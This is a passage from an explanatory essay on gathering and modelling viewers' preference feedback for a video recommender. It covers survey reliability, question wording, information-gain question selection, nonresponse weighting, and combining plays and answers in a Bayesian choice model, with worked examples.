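Most of these studies measure agreement between people, which matters less for a model of one person. Two experts who disagree about brush technique may both be aiming at a shared standard, so one of them could be wrong, whereas viewers who disagree about comedy may all be right about their own tastes. Broukhim and colleagues needed to average about nine people's ratings to get reliable scores for an answer. A service that models one viewer's tastes can't average her ratings with other people's, so it has to check whether she would respond the same way again.

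In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". One would expect stronger preferences to be more consistent, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

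A repeat rate of 68% sounds close to guessing, but it allows for a fairly strong preference. If the viewer favours the documentary with probability p each time, independently, she gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% when p = 0.8. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores ties on the second occasion, so it is only a rough guide. It also implies a limit on any preference model: if her answers vary this much, even a perfect model would predict a single answer correctly only about 80% of the time.

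Ratings can vary just as much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a public dataset in which people rated AI answers from 1 to 100. One person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, a user said hello and the AI offered to help. Another person twice rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, giving it 87 once and 54 the other time. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the scores differed, so the examples don't show how often ratings vary this much.

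A routine greeting gives people almost nothing to have a preference about, but the form still required a number. The rating therefore contains no information, and the service should have let the person skip it. The answer about Kanye can seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which description came to mind. Here the two ratings reflect real considerations, and a more specific question would have helped. A random error term in the choice formula would treat both cases as noise.

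A service should repeat a small share of its questions and let people answer any of them without stating a preference. "About the same" and "I don't know" should be separate options, because a viewer who enjoyed two documentaries equally has given the service information about their preferences, while one who has forgotten both has not. Repeated questions also let the service estimate β for each format, which helps when one model has to learn from both.

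### How wording changes the answer

People can answer a question consistently and still interpret it differently from how the service intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each may give the same rating every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. Asking people what they think the question means can reveal it, and this is best done before the survey goes out to thousands of others.

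The wording of the thing people judge matters too. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI were, and found three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. Three pairs are too few to show how common such large differences are. On a video service, viewers might similarly react to a title or description instead of the programme.

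The largest recent comparison of question wordings comes from Meta. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports on three questions that a social media platform showed to people in 18 countries straight after a recommended video. The questions asked how far the video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were "to return to [Platform] to view more posts like this". Each question used a five-point scale and ran as a separate survey. The surveys appeared at random points in the feed, whether people had watched the video or skipped it, so the sample included videos that people rejected.

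The answers overlapped but were not interchangeable. Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each person's answers for each type of content, then correlated the averages. The return question had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with the match to interests. A correlation of 0.63 means that the two sets of averages share about 40% of their variance.

The overlap also depended on the type of video. For content such as learning, motivation and DIY, the return question overlapped more with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it overlapped more with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). A person's answer to "will you come back for this?" may therefore reflect usefulness for some types of video and curiosity for others.

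Bakhshi and colleagues then tested which answers helped to predict whether a person would return the next day, meaning that they watched more than a minimal amount of recommended video. The starting model already used 28 days of past activity, what the person did that day, and details of the video and the person. The researchers added the answers to one question at a time:

| Information in the model | Number of answers | Accuracy for next-day return |
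|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | None | 78.0% |
| Plus match to interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Plus worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the return question made a significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for people who had little history on the platform. Meta later built a model that predicts these answers for people it has not asked, and used it in ranking.

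The result is good evidence that people's answers about returning add information missing from the record of their behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the value of a particular video. One clip seldom decides whether somebody opens an app the next day, so her answer may largely reflect how often she uses the app anyway. Asking the same person about several videos would help to check this. If she answers "very likely" after every one, the question is measuring her usual use of the app.

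### Return and wellbeing

The test also favoured the question that came closest to describing the outcome. Someone who opens the app compulsively can truthfully say that she is very likely to return and that the last hour was not worth her time. Her first answer would be more useful for predicting next-day return, but a service designed to support her wellbeing would need the second.

"Worth your time" could therefore still be a good measure of value, even though it did not improve the forecast. Her answer may describe her evening accurately but be of little help in predicting what she will do tomorrow. The study did not measure wellbeing, so it also does not show that the question is a good measure of wellbeing. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the answers with something other than use, such as whether people are still glad of what they watched a month later.

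Meta's question might still be useful, because people tend to avoid things they find worthless, and the correlation of 0.63 suggests that likely return and perceived worth often go together. But the link was weakest for celebrities, technology and fashion, so a service that relied on intended return would learn least in those areas about whether people felt their time was well spent. Bakhshi and colleagues limit their claim to short-term return, and say that their results don't establish longer-run value for users.

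### Reasons, buttons and other feedback

A free-text reason can explain an answer that a number leaves ambiguous. Bansal and colleagues asked people for their reasons and found a case where those comparing two AI answers preferred the denser one and called the other dull, while those rating the answers singly marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Without the reasons, the two formats would just have seemed to conflict. Writing a reason takes more effort than tapping a score, so a service should ask for one only when an answer is surprising, such as Ben's 2 for a documentary that most people like.

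"Show me less" buttons let people complain without waiting for a survey. A click shows that someone wants less of something, but not what. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who clicks "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible, and may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer about cars. A short follow-up question, "less of this person or less of this topic?", would resolve the ambiguity but require one more tap. People also use the buttons rarely, perhaps once a month, while they like or comment on posts every day. Some click "Show Less" on posts they have liked, possibly because they have seen enough of that kind.

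People can also give feedback on features, or show directly what they want. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) compares six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between features. On a video service, a viewer might build her own playlist as a demonstration, reorder a suggested one as a correction, or say that she prefers programmes under half an hour. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, feedback about features generally worked best. But real viewers may not know which features matter to them, and the experiments did not test this because a computer generated all of the feedback from a known set of scores.

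### Matching questions to purposes

A service can combine formats. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to put the paintings in order and ratings to place that order on the 1–5 scale. Paintings on which the experts' ratings closely agreed served as reference points. The researchers kept the scores of these paintings near their average ratings and used the comparisons to position the rest. With the reference points, two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. For a single viewer, the reference points could be a few videos that she has rated the same way more than once.

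| Purpose | Question to use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether anything on offer was good enough | Satisfaction rating | Check how the person uses the scale |
| Choose between two similar options | Pairwise judgement | Ask only if she knows both, and randomise the order |
| Tell a strict marker from an unhappy one | Comparison with doing something else | Name a realistic alternative |
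| Learn how much an improvement matters | "Slightly or much better", or willingness to pay | Treat stated amounts of money as hypothetical |
| Judge whether time was well spent | "Was this worth your time?" | Do not discard it for failing to predict return |
| Forecast return to the service | "How likely are you to return for more like this?" | Do not read the answer as wellbeing |
| Explain a surprising answer | Free-text reason | Use it sparingly, because it takes effort |
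| Let people stop unwanted content | "Show me less" button | Ask whether the topic or the source is the problem |
| Estimate how noisy the answers are | The same question again, days later | Hide the earlier answer |

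## Deciding when to ask, and correcting for who answers

Asking every viewer about every video would be disruptive, as Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues point out in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. On the Google recommender they studied, people answered only about 2% of the surveys they saw. A service therefore has to choose a few plays to ask about, and then correct for the people who didn't answer.

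### Random and targeted questions

Random asking, which gives every play the same chance of prompting a question, is better for measuring how satisfied people are. For learning a person's tastes quickly, it is better to use targeted asking, in which the service picks the questions that should improve its preference model the most.

Suppose people play 1,000 videos in an evening. The model's predictions are confident for 800 of these plays, and people enjoy 90% of those. Its predictions are uncertain for the other 200, and people enjoy half of those. Overall, people enjoy 82% of the plays. If the service asks only about the 200, half the answers will be favourable, and anyone who treats that as a score for the whole service will greatly underestimate it. A random sample of 100 plays would give about 82%, but about 80 of the questions would be about plays that the model could already predict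 fairly well.

The service can do both if it records the chance that each play had of prompting a question. Say it asks about each confident play with probability 0.05 and each unsure play with probability 0.5, and everyone answers. On average it gets 40 answers about the first kind, 36 of them favourable, and 100 about the second kind, 50 of them favourable. The raw figure is 61%. Dividing by the chance of being asked, as in the correction for unequal exposure, gives

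favourable answers: 36 / 0.05 + 50 / 0.5 = 820

all answers: 40 / 0.05 + 100 / 0.5 = 1,000

which is 82% again. The correction works only because the confident plays kept some chance of prompting a question.

A service should keep some of its questions random whenever it reports average satisfaction, compares two versions of itself, or relies on a model that could be confidently wrong. The random share can be small, but each random answer about a play the model was confident about already counts as 20 plays here, and a smaller share would make the average vary more. Random questions matter less in a short session with one person, such as someone teaching a robot arm, where the aim is to learn what she wants before she gets bored.

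Targeting questions distorts averages of the answers more than it distorts a fitted model. If the service chooses its questions using only data that the model also has, the choice formula gives each answer the same probability as if the question had been chosen at random. The fitted model's advantage depends on the formula describing well how the user answers.

### Expected information gain

To target its questions, the service needs a measure of how much an answer would teach it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use expected information gain, which is the entropy of the answer minus its expected entropy once the preference is known. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no question with probability p of a yes, it is

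H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 bits when p is 90%, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose the service has two equally likely hypotheses: the viewer prefers documentaries, or she prefers comedy. It could ask whether she liked the theme music, and she would say yes half the time under either hypothesis. It could ask whether she would have been sorry to miss last night's documentary, and she would say yes 90% of the time if she prefers documentaries and 10% of the time if she prefers comedy. Or it could ask whether she ever watches documentaries, and she would say yes every time if she prefers them and 60% of the time if she prefers comedy.

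| Question | Yes, if she prefers documentaries | Yes, if she prefers comedy | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy once the preference is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the theme music? | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Sorry to miss the documentary? | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Ever watch documentaries? | 100% | 60% | 0.72 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.24 bits |

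Her answers to the first two questions are equally hard to predict, but her answer to the first would reveal nothing about her preference. Her answer to the third is easier to predict, with an 80% chance of a yes, but the question is still worth asking because a no would establish her preference. Uncertainty about an answer is therefore a poor guide to how informative the question is.

Volume removal, an established method in robotics, made this mistake. It favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that by its standard no question is better than one comparing an option with itself. They also give the example of a self-driving car that has narrowed its owner's preferred speed for merging into traffic to between 20 and 30 miles an hour. To split that range in half, the car asks whether she would prefer 24.9 or 25.1. She can't tell these apart, so her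 answer would be close to a coin flip even given her exact ideal speed. Expected information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even then, so it favours questions she can answer.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people with simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. In each task people answered 30 questions, half from each method, in a random order that hid which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, those questions also included fewer pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions. The groups were small, and the researchers had first asked people to rank the task's features to help them be consistent, a preparation that viewers answering a pop-up don't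 get.

The service can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from each question's gain, and stop when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. They prove that no series of further questions fixed in advance would then gain more than its total penalty. Suppose the service sets the penalty at 0.1 bits per question. If the viewer says she would have been sorry to miss the documentary, the service is 90% sure that she prefers documentaries. A similar question about another documentary would gain 0.21 bits, so the service asks it. If she says yes again, the service is almost 99% sure and stops, because a third question would gain only 0.03 bits. If she says no, the odds are even again and a third question would gain 0.53 bits. The theory doesn't determine the size of the penalty, so somebody at the service has to choose it.

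### Using behaviour to choose the questions

The service rarely has to start from even odds, because it already has the viewer's plays. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes DemPref, a method for robots that also starts with observed behaviour. A person first demonstrates a task by steering the robot, which then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers. Her demonstration is like a logged choice, and her answers are pairwise judgements.

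DemPref assumes that the utility of a movement is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the gripper gets to its goal and how far it stays from an obstacle, and the robot has to learn the weights. All weights are equally plausible at first, and a demonstration makes those that would score it highly more plausible. DemPref gives the demonstration a low choice scale β because people are bad at steering robot arms. The resulting beliefs about the weights serve as a rough prior, which the comparisons then refine, since it is easier to judge two movements than to produce one.

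Palan and colleagues first used simulated people whose preferences they had set themselves. They compared DemPref, using one demonstration and ten comparisons, with a method that used comparisons alone. To learn the preferences equally well, the comparison-only method needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a goal. Three demonstrations were better than one for landing and, early on, for driving, but worse for the arm. The arm was hard to control, so its demonstrations were poorer, and a prior based on several of them was further from the truth and more confident.

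The researchers then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better after the mixed training, and significantly more of them would choose that method again. They did not find the mixed training significantly easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. This study shows the value of adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it did not test comparisons alone, so the evidence for the value of demonstrations comes from the simulations.

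Behaviour can also supply one of the options in a question. In a variant of DemPref, the person ranks two new movements alongside her own demonstration, and her favourite goes into the next round, so at least one option is always reasonably close to what she wants. In the simulations, this helped most when the demonstration was poor. A video service could ask the viewer to compare two unfamiliar programmes with one she chose herself and finished, once she has seen all three.

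Bıyık and colleagues later proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order, if people behave as the model assumes. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected, but having it first helps the system choose more informative questions. The difference in their simulations was small but consistent. A video service follows this order by default, because it records plays before anyone answers a survey.

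However, the plays may mislead the service at the start. Both DemPref papers cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. If the viewer's late-night plays lead the service to assign a 99% probability to her preferring comedy, the question about missing the documentary has an expected gain of only about 0.02 bits, and the service won't ask it. If the plays came from habit rather than preference, the service won't discover its mistake. Random questions guard against this because they don't depend on the model's current estimates. Giving plays a lower β also helps because the service then takes longer to reach 99%.

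Bıyık and colleagues mention later research in which easy, informative questions could also lead people to think that the robot had not understood something it had already learned. If the viewer has praised three documentaries and is then asked about slapstick, she may conclude that the system ignored her praise. A line such as "We know you like documentaries, and we're checking what else you enjoy" might prevent that.

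### Timing and burden

The sooner a question comes, the less the viewer has to remember. Bakhshi and colleagues placed Meta's surveys directly after a recommended video, with a thumbnail people could replay while answering. Google's surveys asked about an item from a person's recent history, so people may have forgotten more. But asking immediately interrupts whatever the viewer does next, and it records a first impression. Asking the next morning would interrupt less and might show whether she was still glad she had watched. The two answers can differ for good reasons, so the service should record the delay before each question and not pool the answers as if they measured the same thing.

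*Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) models a company that emails customers a questionnaire after a delivery. The expected number of answers is the number of customers who see the questionnaire, times the number of items it asks about, times the share who complete it. The model assumes that this share falls as the questionnaire becomes more demanding. Suppose 1,000 customers receive it, and 30% complete a version with two items, 15% a version with five and 6% a version with ten. The company gets 600, 750 and 600 answers. The longest version brings in as many answers as the shortest, but from 60 people instead of 300, and those 60 are probably unusually patient or unusually fond of the product. A real company would have to measure how its own completion rate changes by sending questionnaires of different lengths to random groups of customers.

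*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes one way that researchers running a news recommender keep their surveys short. They measure each concept with a single item from an established scale, and save questions about personal characteristics for the fifth week of a repeating cycle. Their surveys also reach people whom targeting by clicks would miss. Many newsletter readers look only at the headlines, so satisfied and bored readers alike can have no recorded clicks.

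The service also needs a rule for when to ask again. *Does network quality matter?* (2018) describes a survey inside an app that measures mobile network speed. The app first invited the user to take part. If she dismissed the invitation, the app showed it again with a 15% probability after each later measurement that she started. If she completed the survey, the app didn't ask again for three months. About 15% of users responded, but the study didn't compare this rule with any other, so the rule may not explain the response rate. The stopping rule based on information gain can also limit repeated questions, because the penalty it assigns to a question can rise with the number of similar ones the person has already seen.

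### Whether asking changes behaviour

A question can also change what people do next, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Someone who says that an evening of clips was not worth her time might choose differently the next day. There is little direct evidence of this effect from recommender systems. The Videoland users who reached a question about their intent bookmarked far more than other users, but they may have been keener to begin with. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* notes that almost no published research has examined how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people, or how long the effect lasts.

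Answering a question about future behaviour may change that behaviour. If telling Meta that she is "very likely" to return makes a person slightly more likely to return, her answer will predict her return better than the same opinion would have if nobody had asked. This effect could account for some of the return question's predictive power, but a study that includes only people who answered can't show how much.

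A service can measure how asking a question affects people's later behaviour by randomly choosing some people who never see it and comparing them with everyone else. The comparison has to include everyone the service meant to ask, even those who ignored the question, because people who answer differ from those who don't. This makes the measured effect small. If 5% answer, and answering raises their chance of returning the next day by 4 percentage points, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.2 points. Detecting that takes a very large experiment, but a large service can run one easily, and the same comparison also shows how much the surveys annoy people.

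### How nonresponse distorts an average

Even perfectly random asking does not produce random answers. Nonresponse bias is error that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) measures it as the average for the population minus the average for the people who responded. If r is the response rate, that difference equals

(1 − r) × (average of nonrespondents − average of respondents)

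so the bias grows as the response rate falls or the two groups differ more. If respondents give an average of 4.5 out of 5 and everyone else would have given 4, a 2% response rate makes the raw average about 0.49 too high, and a 50% rate makes it 0.25 too high. The survey that the framework describes had a response rate of about 0.6%, and both the rate and the answers varied between groups of users.

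Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google found that survey response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. They suggest that people respond mainly when they feel strongly, and most of the responses they collected were favourable. Since an unanswered survey has no score, this pattern must come from averages over groups of surveys, and it can't show directly how people who didn't respond felt.

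Suppose the video service asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users whether they are satisfied:

| | Asked | Answered | Satisfied, among those who answered | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 100 (20%) | 80 (80%) | 5 |
| Light users | 500 | 25 (5%) | 10 (40%) | 20 |

The raw figure is 90 satisfied out of 125, or 72%. Heavy users supply four fifths of the answers although they are only half of the people. The service can use inverse-propensity weighting again, this time with the chance of answering, so a heavy user's answer counts 5 times and a light user's 20 times. The weighted figure is

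(80 × 5 + 10 × 20) / (100 × 5 + 25 × 20) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

As with unequal exposure, the correction costs precision. By a standard approximation, the 125 weighted answers are about as precise as 80 unweighted ones.

### Estimating who will answer

Real services have to predict the chance of answering from many traits at once. *USM* (2024) describes a model trained on every survey a platform has shown, with submitted surveys as the positive examples. The model makes a separate prediction for each type of survey. The platform then weights each answer by the inverse of its predicted chance, both in training and in testing its satisfaction model.

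Google's version trains one neural network to predict whether a person will respond to a survey and how satisfied she will be. Because 98% of surveys went unanswered, Christakopoulou and colleagues trained the response predictor on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then adjusted its predictions to match the true response rate. They also limited the weights to a range set by the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates. These limits make the estimate steadier but leave some bias. In the example above, capping the light users' weight at 10 would give 67%, between the raw 72% and the corrected 60%.

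The weighted model made smaller errors for people who were unlikely to respond and did no worse for the rest. This test could only use surveys that people had answered, so a live experiment that covered people whether or not they answered gives better evidence. In that experiment, ranking videos with the weighted model reduced signs of dissatisfying use overall, and reduced them more among people who seldom respond.

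*SAQRec*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues at Renmin University in Beijing and the video platform Kuaishou, describes a pop-up that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers yes or no. The data cover 9,756 users over one week in 2023, with about 6.5 million interactions and 62,000 answers, of which 71% were favourable. The answers were subject to selection twice, because the platform chose which users and videos got a questionnaire, and then many people ignored it. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of observing an answer for each user and video, and weighted each answer by the inverse of that chance when training a satisfaction model. That model then helped to train the recommender.

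Removing the weighting made the recommender slightly worse. In a test where it had to pick out the next video a person clicked from 100 candidates, it ranked the right one first 36.4% of the time with the weighting and 35.2% without it. Because the target was a click, this shows that corrected answers help predict behaviour, but not whether they bring the satisfaction model closer to what people feel. In a week-long live test, the whole system raised watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback, but the test did not isolate the effect of the weighting. The satisfaction model also learned only from users who had given both favourable and unfavourable answers, so its training data excludes people who always say yes or always say no, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

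Keeping the two kinds of selection separate makes them easier to correct. The chance that an answer enters the data is the chance that the service asks, times the chance that the person answers when asked. The service sets the first chance and can log it, so it needs to estimate only the second. If it asks about half the plays of some kind and people answer 4% of the time, the combined chance is 2% and each answer gets a weight of 50.

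Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), another group from Renmin and Kuaishou, avoided the first kind of selection in *KuaiLive-M3* by giving questionnaires to eligible live-stream viewers uniformly at random. They asked viewers how often the platform should recommend the streamer (whenever they go live, occasionally or never) and why. Answering was still voluntary, so nonresponse remained. The answers were also sparse, with 25,403 against nearly 36 million recorded plays over four weeks, or about one for every 1,400 plays.

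### Balancing the people who answer

A response model can predict well on the whole and still leave the weighted respondents too old or too active. Covariate-balancing propensity scores address this directly. A propensity here is the chance that a person answers, and covariates are her recorded traits. The method chooses the propensities so that, for every trait,

sum over those who answered of (trait ÷ propensity) = sum over everyone asked of the trait

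The condition already holds for heavy and light users, because 100 / 0.2 and 25 / 0.05 both equal 500. With many traits, a model fitted only to predict who answers might not satisfy it.

Bakhshi and colleagues used this method for Meta's surveys, with traits including age group, region, time on the platform and level of activity. The equation they print is the one that ordinary logistic regression solves, so their later check is better evidence that the weights worked. For each trait, they divided the difference in averages between the weighted respondents and the target population by the trait's standard deviation, and every result was below 0.1. For example, if ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, the average ages would differ by less than 1.2 years. A check of averages can miss combinations, such as too few young people among the heavy users, unless the service includes those combinations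 as traits.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) warns that nonresponse can also bias an experiment, even when a company randomly assigns people to two versions of a product, because the version may affect who answers. Suppose a new version leaves everyone exactly as satisfied as before but doubles the light users' response rate to 10%. They now give 50 answers, 20 of them satisfied, and the raw figure falls from 72% to 67%. The new version looks worse only because more of the less satisfied users answered. Recalculating the weights for the new version gives 60% again. The paper argues that, for one of the effects it considers, a simple regression that controls for people's traits may do about as well as more complicated methods.

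### Differences that weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, those who answer feel the same on average as those who don't. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 500 light users are satisfied, and that 10% of them answer, compared with 3.75% of the 400 who are dissatisfied. The service receives 10 favourable answers and 15 unfavourable ones, as in the table. If the heavy users' answers are representative, true satisfaction is 50%, but the weighted figure is still 60%. No weights based on heavy or light use can correct this, because satisfied and dissatisfied light users get the same weight.

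Recording more traits helps if they are related both to answering and to satisfaction. People's behaviour after a video may be useful here. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) finds a strong correlation between people's answers to a one-question survey and their later behaviour, such as likes and viewing time. But that correlation comes only from people who answered. If people with the same recorded traits differ in satisfaction depending on whether they answered, the data can't reveal it. Without assumptions about the 875 people who didn't answer, we can conclude from the survey only that between 9% and 96.5% of the 1,000 are satisfied.

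To learn more, the service has to hear from some of the people who ignored it. It could pick 50 of the 475 silent light users at random and try harder to reach them, with a reminder or a small reward. In this example, about 19% of them would be satisfied, compared with 40% of the light users who answered the first time. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes would lower the estimate for light users to 20% and the overall estimate to 50%. Some of the 50 will ignore the second request too, so a gap would remain, but it would be much smaller.

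## Fitting one model to choices and answers

The service now has a long log of the viewer's plays and a short list of her answers. The simplest assumption that lets one model learn from both is that they reflect the same utilities and differ only in how noisy they are. This won't hold if she plays what tempts her and praises what she admires, but it lets us calculate how many plays a single answer should outweigh.

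### One likelihood for each source

The model starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible set of utilities before any data about this viewer arrive. Each source then contributes a likelihood, meaning the probability of the recorded data if those utilities were the true ones. Multiplying everything together gives the posterior, the updated probability of each set of utilities:

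posterior ∝ prior × P(plays | utilities) × P(judgements | utilities) × P(ratings | utilities)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, an answer has the same effect whether it comes before or after the plays.

The likelihood for plays is the multinomial logit, which is the logistic choice formula for a longer menu. With βₚ as the choice scale for plays,

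P(plays j) = exp(βₚ × U(j)) / (sum of exp(βₚ × U(i)) over every option i on the screen)

The model needs the logged list of options because the sum runs over them. For pairwise judgements we can use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the same formula with two options and a separate choice scale, βₐ, for answers. We can also use other likelihoods instead. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that if the random disturbances are Gaussian rather than Gumbel, the result is a probit model. They also give a model in which people can't distinguish two options with very similar utilities, which would suit the answer "about the same".

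Ratings need a link between utility, which can be any number, and a scale from 1 to 5. The ordered logit model provides one. It supposes that a person adds a random disturbance to the utility and compares the result with a series of cutpoints, the thresholds between one rating and the next. A five-point scale has four cutpoints, c₁ to c₄, and

P(rating of k or lower) = F(βᵣ × (cₖ − U)), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

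The probability of a rating of exactly 3 is the probability of 3 or lower minus the probability of 2 or lower. The cutpoints can be unevenly spaced, since turning a 4 into a 5 may take a much bigger improvement than turning a 2 into a 3.

Cutpoints also describe how strictly a person rates. Suppose Ana and Ben both value a documentary at 1, with βᵣ = 1. Ana's cutpoints are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and each of Ben's is 2 units higher.

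| Rating | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 23% |
| 3 | 26% | 32% |
| 4 | 35% | 13% |
| 5 | 27% | 5% |

Ana gives the documentary a 4 or 5 on 62% of occasions and Ben on only 18%, although they value it equally. Ratings alone can't confirm that the difference comes from their cutpoints. If Ben had Ana's cutpoints and valued every video 2 units less, his ratings would have the same probabilities. Judgements that compare a video with doing something else can distinguish the two explanations, if the model gives that alternative a utility of 0 for both people.

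All these formulas treat an answer as a kind of choice. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train puts a survey respondent who picks a number from 1 to 5 in the same category as a customer who picks a product. Reward-rational choice, a framework by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), extends this idea to many other kinds of feedback, and Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use it for robots in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Under this framework, whatever a person does counts as a choice from a set of alternatives, some of which may be only implicit. The analyst works out what each alternative would have produced and assumes that the person favours better outcomes according to the logistic formula. Someone who presses a robot's stop button at step 7 has chosen step 7 over every other stopping point, and a viewer who abandons a five-minute clip after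 four minutes has chosen four minutes over the other possible lengths. The analyst still has to supply the set of alternatives and the choice scale.

### A worked example

Let d be the utility of a documentary minus the utility of a comedy clip. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that d can only be −1, 0 or +1, and that all three are equally likely at the start. The viewer has had both videos on her screen four times, and has played the clip three times and the documentary once. With βₚ = 1, the likelihoods are

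| d | Chance that she plays the documentary | Likelihood of the four plays | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (prefers the clip) | 0.27 | 0.27 × 0.73³ = 0.105 | 0.58 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.50³ = 0.063 | 0.34 |
| +1 (prefers the documentary) | 0.73 | 0.73 × 0.27³ = 0.014 | 0.08 |

The likelihoods add up to 0.182, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior.

The service then asks which she prefers, and she says the documentary. With βₐ = 2, the chance of this answer is 0.12 if d = −1, 0.50 if d = 0 and 0.88 if d = +1. Multiplying these by the probabilities after the plays gives 0.069, 0.172 and 0.069, and dividing by their total gives 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22. One answer has offset a net two plays, so a preference for the clip and a preference for the documentary are now equally probable.

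The general rule is

log odds of +1 against −1 = βₚ × (documentary plays − clip plays) + βₐ × (answers for the documentary − answers for the clip)

where the log odds are the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Here they are 1 × (1 − 3) + 2 × 1 = 0. The ratio βₐ / βₚ is therefore an exchange rate between the two sources. With a different βₐ, the same answer leads to a different conclusion:

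| d | After the plays | Answer with βₐ = 1 | Answer with βₐ = 2 | Answer with βₐ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| +1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

If her answers are as noisy as her plays, the answer cancels one net play, and the clip stays ahead of the documentary. If βₐ = 4, the documentary moves well ahead.

In all three cases the most probable conclusion is that she is indifferent. Raising βₐ further wouldn't change this. Even with perfectly reliable answers, the probability of indifference would be about 0.69, because an indifferent person who has to name one video still names the documentary half the time. Letting her say "about the same" would make the question more useful.

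Real logs are much longer than four plays. If the viewer chose between the two genres 200 times and played comedy 150 times, comedy leads by 100 plays. At an exchange rate of 2, offsetting that lead would take 50 answers, and few people will give that many. The model therefore follows the plays almost entirely, unless the analyst has reason to think that they are very noisy or reflect fewer separate decisions than they seem to.

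### When observations are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are conditionally independent. This means that once we know the utilities, one observation doesn't help us predict another. Plays and answers should still agree with each other, since both depend on the same utilities, but their random disturbances must be independent.

Suppose the viewer's three clips all came from one evening, when she picked the first and autoplay started the other two, so she chose the clip only once. If we count one play of each video, the probabilities after the plays are 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31. Her answer, with βₐ = 2, then changes them to 0.07, 0.39 and 0.54. With this count, she probably prefers the documentary, whereas counting three clip plays made the two preferences equally likely. A bad mood or a tiring week can have a similar effect to autoplay, but is harder to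 find in the log.

Morikawa and colleagues considered this problem in their rail study, where the same travellers supplied both actual trips and survey answers. They explain that if the random errors in a traveller's trips and answers are related, the combined estimates still approach the true values as the sample grows, but the usual margins of error are wrong. This is less reassuring for a single viewer, because a service with five of her answers can't rely on a large sample, and double counting can change the estimate of her preferences as well as its margin of error.

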